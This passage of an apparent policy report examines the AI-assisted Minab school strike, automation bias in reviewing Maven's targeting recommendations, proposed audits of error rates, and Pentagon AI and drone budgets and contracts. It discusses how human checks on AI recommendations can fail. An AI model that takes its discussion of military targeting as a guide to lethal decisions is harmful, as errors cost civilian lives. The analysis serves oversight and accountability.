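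In October, Bloomberg made the most direct connection to AI, citing people involved in the internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes Bloomberg's findings. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on the lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. There does not appear to be similar reporting on Lamerd.

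These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. If Bloomberg's sources are right, people left a false entry in a database, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and other people approved the recommendation. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but automation bias is still possible because it is an error made by the human who decides.

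It is harder to say whether the school would have survived without Maven. The record was wrong before any software used it, and planners with paper files could have made the same mistake, as American forces have in earlier wars. But a planner with fewer targets and an afternoon for each might have found the school's website by looking up the building. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Staff had prepared many of these targets over several years, so the strike rate doesn't show how long they spent reviewing each one, but the total gives an idea of how many files somebody had to recheck before the war began.

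Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody had challenged. In his view, AI that merely automates the military's existing procedures can produce such mistakes faster. He was more concerned with whether anyone checks the result afterwards than with whether a human or a machine decides.

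Lewis also thinks AI tools could help prevent such deaths, but militaries rarely ask for this. Software could compare every proposed target with public maps and flag any that appear to be a school. This check takes seconds and works as well for 1,000 targets as for ten, so it is one of the few safeguards that can keep up with a faster staff. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

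This is the supporters' best argument, because it uses the machine's speed to check recommendations. The argument holds only if the check uses different information from the recommendation. A second model reading the same outdated database would have confirmed that the school was a military facility, and its agreement would have made the reviewers more confident.

### What the department could publish

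The published evidence supports part of each side's case. Maven makes targeting much faster, and people who get a machine's advice, including trained cadets, accept some of its errors. The evidence does not show whether Maven has raised or lowered the share of strikes that hit the wrong thing. Minab can't settle this either, since one terrible mistake among 13,000 targets is consistent with a very low error rate or, if most mistakes went unnoticed, a high one.

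The most useful figure would be the share of targets that were misidentified, estimated from a random sample of the strikes. Assessors from outside Central Command would establish what each target was and compare that with what its file recorded. The sample has to be large because errors may be rare. If 1 percent of targets were wrong, a sample of 100 might well contain no errors, while a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten and put the true rate between about 0.5 and 2 percent. Assessors should count a strike on a school as an error even if the missile hit the intended building, because the target was still misidentified.

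The department should report that share together with the number of targets and the minutes of human review each one received. Any of these figures can mislead by itself, as in the example of the invented staff that had a lower error rate but a higher death toll. The department could also publish how often reviewers rejected Maven's recommendations and how often later evidence proved the reviewers right. A rejection rate near zero could mean that Maven's recommendations were excellent or that nobody was really checking them.

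An exercise could separate those explanations. Organizers would plant errors in some old target files, such as a base that has since become a hospital. They would randomly give some officers two minutes per file and others twenty, and show Maven's recommendation to half of each group. If officers with two minutes caught nearly as many errors as those with twenty, Feldstein's worry about short review times would be much less justified. If officers who saw the recommendation caught fewer errors than those who didn't, the department would have measured automation bias in its own staff, and could repeat the exercise after training to see whether the training had helped.

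The department could publish all of these shares and averages without revealing a target, a source or how Maven works. The findings on Minab are more sensitive because they concern a particular site and specific officers, but the department could release a version with names and intelligence sources removed. Representative Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat, asked Hegseth on 13 October for the inquiry's status and a release date. The released version would help answer the question of speed only if it stated when Maven recommended the school, who reviewed the recommendation, and how long they had.

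## What the money buys

Gemini, GenAI.mil's main product, seems to cost the Pentagon almost nothing for now. Press reports nevertheless often put GenAI.mil's user numbers next to very large sums. Constantin, for example, cited the Pentagon's $54.6 billion request for fiscal 2027 alongside the user count and wrote that the scale of spending matched the scale of adoption. The Pentagon wanted that money mainly for drones, and Congress has not approved most of it.

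Such reports also give different kinds of sums. Suppose the CDAO wants a translation tool. It requests $10 million, and Congress approves $8 million. The CDAO then signs a contract with a ceiling of $20 million, the most it may spend under the contract over several years. It orders $3 million of work, which "obligates" (legally commits) that amount, and has paid $2 million by the end of the year. The ceiling is the largest of the five figures and the least reliable measure of what the department spent.

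### The companies' contracts

The July 2025 contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were worth "up to $200 million" each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*), for a combined maximum of $800 million. The Decoder described the contracts as a way to test models and agents before wider use, so they helped prepare for GenAI.mil, but their value is not its price.

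The department obligated just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, about 1 percent of the contract's ceiling, according to its public notice of the award in June 2025. It may have ordered much more since then, but it does not appear to have published a running total for any of the four companies. A ceiling does not entitle a company to the rest of the money. The department cut ties with Anthropic after about seven months, regardless of how much remained under its contract.

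The Pentagon published no prices for the eight agreements of May 2026, so any total for its AI deals that includes them is a guess.

### What GenAI.mil costs

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, agreed with Google on a price of $0.47 per agency for Gemini for Government (GSA, 2025). The price covers one year, and the offer runs through 2026, according to FedScoop.

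GenAI.mil seems to use this deal. TBPN Digest's *Under Secretary Emil Michael* (2025), a machine-generated summary of a launch-day interview, links GenAI.mil to the deal but gives the price as 47 cents per user. GSA is the better source because it negotiated the agreement. Even at 47 cents per user, access for three million people would cost only about $1.4 million.

Google is therefore charging the department far less than its full rate. It has good reason to, because hundreds of thousands of people are learning its product at work and building agents with its tools, which will make it harder for the department to leave. At $20 a month, the price of a consumer ChatGPT subscription, GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users would cost about $400 million a year. A customer this large would get a discount, but even a tenth of that would be a big increase over what the department pays now. The department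 does not appear to have announced what it will pay Google from January 2027, or what it pays for ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government.

Besides the license, the department has to pay for trainers, security tests and the engineers who maintain the closed environment, and it has not published a total cost. At 47 cents, the license pays for itself if it saves an agency one minute of work, so whether the platform is worth its cost depends almost entirely on these other expenses and on the hours staff spend learning the tools and checking the results.

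### The $54.6 billion request

The $54.6 billion is the request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and the software for controlling them. The office took over the work of Replicator, a Biden-era program to buy thousands of cheap drones. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget and $53.6 billion depended on a separate reconciliation bill.

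The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists the $53.6 billion under the heading "Drone Dominance" and divides it into five parts:

| Part | Request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | $16.9 billion | Unmanned systems for use in the air, on land, and on and under the sea |
| Counter-unmanned systems | $14.4 billion | Protecting more than 250 sites against drones |
| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | Supplying autonomous systems under attack, with leased sites and thousands of containers |
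| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software and controls that let the systems work together |
| Force generation | $4.3 billion | Operators, exercises and upkeep |

Only collaborative autonomy, about 8 percent of the total, is mainly for software. Many of the drones will also use AI, for instance to recognize a target, but spare batteries are not AI spending in any useful sense. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, described the $53.6 billion to reporters as money for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics," according to DefenseScoop (2026). The $54.6 billion is therefore not the defense AI budget, and it also leaves out a $46 billion request for AI computing, listed separately in the same document.

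The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, so the $53.6 billion request was about 240 times as large. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as probably the largest one-year rise for any defense program or office. However, the department calls the request a "multi-year investment." If it spread the money evenly over five years, the group would have about $11 billion a year, still nearly fifty times its 2026 budget.

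Constantin compared the $54.6 billion with $13.4 billion for "AI and autonomy" the year before. The first figure is for one office and the second is for a broad category of spending, so the fourfold difference does not measure growth in the same spending. Bloomberg's $75 billion covers drones and counter-drone technology across the whole request.

### Stanley's AI Arsenal

Stanley's plan for the department's own computing power is called the "AI Arsenal." In his May testimony, Stanley divided it into three tiers:

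- National centers of 100 megawatts and more would train the largest models on classified data. A center of 100 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes. The department would build these centers next to power plants that the services are planning for their bases.
- Regional centers of 10 megawatts and more would serve the combatant commands and intelligence agencies. Their staff could adapt a model to local needs, such as the dialects in intercepted calls from the Middle East.
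- Portable units of up to 1 megawatt would go on trucks, trains and ships. They would analyze drone video and other data on the spot, even with no connection to the outside.

A ship's crew could then keep using a model after an enemy jams the ship's satellite link. On land, the regional centers could ease the shortage of chips on the classified networks.

Stanley gave no cost for his plan. The closest figure is the $46 billion request for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure," which covers a core for training models, regional centers and containerized computing for units in the field. These closely match Stanley's tiers, so the money was probably meant for the same plan, though the overview does not use the name he uses for it. The actual cost could be higher because he also expects companies to invest.

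Of the $46 billion, $29.5 billion is for equipment bought through the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The Defense Information Systems Agency would get $12.3 billion for operations and $4.2 billion for equipment. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* covered only the $4.2 billion. It found that the program had received no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026 and that the department had asked for none in the regular 2027 budget.

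Stanley said the department would build on "640 million acres" of its own land. That figure is roughly all the land the federal government owns, and other agencies manage most of it as forest, range and parks. The department has plenty of room for data centers on its bases, but power and chips are harder to find. Stanley expects to avoid the usual wait of three to five years by using companies' existing data centers while the department builds its own.

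The department also requested $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence," whose details are classified, and $500 million for the pace-setting projects. Of these requests, the $500 million is the most closely related to GenAI.mil, but officials said it would be used for cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance, and did not mention the platform. Together with the computing centers, these requests total $48.9 billion. This is a better measure of the new AI money the department sought, though it excludes AI in the services' regular programs.

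### What Congress had approved by December 2026

All of the $48.9 billion and nearly all of the drone money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget bills by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The department wanted $350 billion through reconciliation, on top of its regular budget. The White House argued in *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026) that the procedure would stop Democrats from demanding more domestic spending in return.

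Hurst gave more practical reasons, saying the department would have longer to commit the money, which suits one-time increases and technology that changes quickly. In April, Breaking Defense called the plan a gamble because Democrats might win a chamber of Congress in November.

They won both. Before the election, the House had adopted, by a two-vote margin, a budget resolution that left room for $60 billion for defense. Such a resolution allows Congress to write a reconciliation bill but provides no money itself. The Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the election, according to Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill*. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that a reconciliation bill was now unlikely.

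Hegseth still asked for "$350 billion at a minimum" before the new Congress takes over in January (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that sum was "not going to happen." He thought any bill would have to be much smaller and deal with the costs of operations in Venezuela and Iran.

The regular budget has moved further. The House Appropriations Committee included $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in its bill, which was on its way to the full House in June, according to MeriTalk. That is less than 2 percent of what the department wanted for the group, but more than four times what the group had in 2026. In November, Senate appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation requests into the regular budget, with drones among the priorities, according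 to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). It is unclear how much of that money would go to the group or to computing centers.

Congress does not appear to have passed either a reconciliation bill or a final defense spending bill for fiscal 2027 by early December. The defense policy act can't fill the gap because it sets rules and creates organizations but does not provide money. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) describes a Senate committee's plan for a command under a four-star general. Congress could create that command but give it very little to spend.

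### The strategy's other sources

In his January memo, Hegseth told the department to use two sources of money besides the 2027 budget. The first was the One Big Beautiful Bill, the reconciliation law Congress passed in the summer of 2025. The second was a "Joint Acceleration Reserve," which he described only as "expanded budget withhold" flexibility. This probably means senior leaders hold back part of the money already budgeted for other programs and give it to projects they want to speed up. He did not say how much would come from either source.

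If a new model on GenAI.mil unexpectedly needed more computing power in March, officials could use the reserve to pay for it without waiting for the next budget. But another program would lose that money, and outsiders can't judge whether the trade was worthwhile unless the department reports both what GenAI.mil gained and what the other program lost.

Commands also buy AI software from their operations and maintenance accounts, which pay for training, repairs and fuel. Lackey (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the war with Iran had drained these accounts. In June the White House asked for $87.6 billion in emergency money, including $67.1 billion for defense, but set aside nothing specifically for AI software. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy." Lackey acknowledged that his company, Onebrief, sells planning software to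 the military, so he would benefit from a dedicated fund. His point about competition for money is still sound, because a commander who has to choose between flight hours and a planning tool may reasonably choose the flight hours.

### The case for spending and the problem of absorption

Stanley argues for the drone money mainly on price. He told Congress that firing a missile that costs millions at a $20,000 drone is "a losing equation." Ukraine makes millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each. This is a convincing reason to buy cheap drones and cheap defenses against them, but it doesn't show that $53.6 billion is the right amount.

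For the computing centers, he contrasted China's much larger state investment with the "tens of billions" in coordinated federal spending. He also said American companies spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and that the CDAO should use this private investment rather than try to outspend it. That weakens the comparison with China and makes it less clear why the department needs its own centers. The best reason is that it can't train a model on its most sensitive data in an ordinary commercial data center. This justifies some secure capacity, but the department could rent much of the rest.

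The main objection is that the department may not be able to spend so much money well. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says the department had obligated only half of its money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after the law passed. That was slower than with ordinary appropriations. An office with $225.9 million could hardly have hired enough people within a few months to manage $54.6 billion.

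Hurst could reply that the slow spending is deliberate, because the department chose reconciliation partly so that it could wait for good opportunities. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees the department's resource planning, said it did not intend to choose one drone and buy it "forever." It would buy small lots, learn from them and move on to other models, which would help the group avoid stockpiling drones that are obsolete by the time a war starts.

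The committee's other complaint is harder to answer. Companies build factories when they expect years of orders, and a single large payment gives them little reason to expect that. The problem is at least as serious for computing. A data center needs electricity and staff every year and new chips every few years, so a department that uses one-time money to build it still has to pay for these from later budgets.

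### Oversight and fast-track contracts

The department's public justification for the $46 billion is a single paragraph that omits how many centers the money would build, where they would be and how many chips they would hold. Members of Congress may have received more detail in private, and Stanley promised them updates. Newsroom America reported that the department failed its ninth audit in November.

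Some senators want better information about large AI contractors. In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a proposal for new reporting requirements for these companies. The bill would help Congress follow AI models after the department has bought them, but the $46 billion request gives so little detail that it needs scrutiny before Congress approves the money.

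The way the department buys AI also makes oversight harder. Stanley's 45-day awards are other transaction agreements, as was OpenAI's June 2025 award. These agreements are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. A start-up can sign one without first building the accounting system that many defense contracts require. If a company won its trial through a competition and the trial succeeds, the department can give it a production contract without another competition.

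Critics of these agreements worry that the department learns less about a company's costs and may commit to a supplier after a short trial. The first competition might be for a $2 million test, and the production contract that follows could be worth a hundred times as much. Rivals may have better models by the time that contract is awarded but no chance to bid on it.

Supporters reply that slow contracting delivers outdated models and that small companies may run out of money while they wait. Lackey cites a report that new defense technology companies receive less than 1 percent of Pentagon contract dollars. A small first order also limits the loss if a product fails.

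Fast contracts make sense for trials. The danger is greatest when a trial turns into a long-term purchase, and the department could reduce that danger by publishing the trial results and inviting rivals to take the same test before it signs. That might add some weeks, but the department would learn whether it is about to buy the best product.

### The figures compared

| Figure | Source | Type | What it covers |
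|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $200 million each | Albon | Contract ceiling | July 2025 contracts with four AI companies |
| Just under $2 million | Department contract notice | Obligated at signing | OpenAI's award only |
| No figure | Department announcement | Prices not published | The eight agreements of May 2026 |
| $0.47 per agency | GSA | Promotional price | One year of Gemini for Government |
| $225.9 million | Breaking Defense | Money received, fiscal 2026 | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group |
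| $54.6 billion | Breaking Defense | Budget request, fiscal 2027 | The same group, mainly drones, defenses against them and logistics |
| $53.6 billion of that | Department of War | Request dependent on reconciliation | "Drone Dominance" |
| $1 billion | House Appropriations Committee | Committee bill, not yet law | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group |
| $75 billion | Bloomberg Government | Budget request, fiscal 2027 | All drones and counter-drone technology, including most of the $54.6 billion |
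| $46 billion | Department of War | Request dependent on reconciliation | AI computing, probably including the AI Arsenal |
| $2.4 billion | Department of War | Request dependent on reconciliation | AI-enabled deterrence, details classified |
| $500 million | Department of War | Request dependent on reconciliation | Additional money for the pace-setting projects |
| $350 billion | Department of War | Request dependent on reconciliation | All defense purposes, including the four reconciliation requests above |
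| $60 billion | Mesa | Room in a House budget plan | All defense purposes |
| Nearly $69 billion | Newsroom America | Senate bill, not yet law | Reconciliation requests moved to the regular budget |
| $87.6 billion | Lackey | Emergency request | War costs, munitions and other needs, with no line for AI software |
| Sum not stated | Department of War | Money voted in 2025 and money held back from other programs | The strategy's first year |
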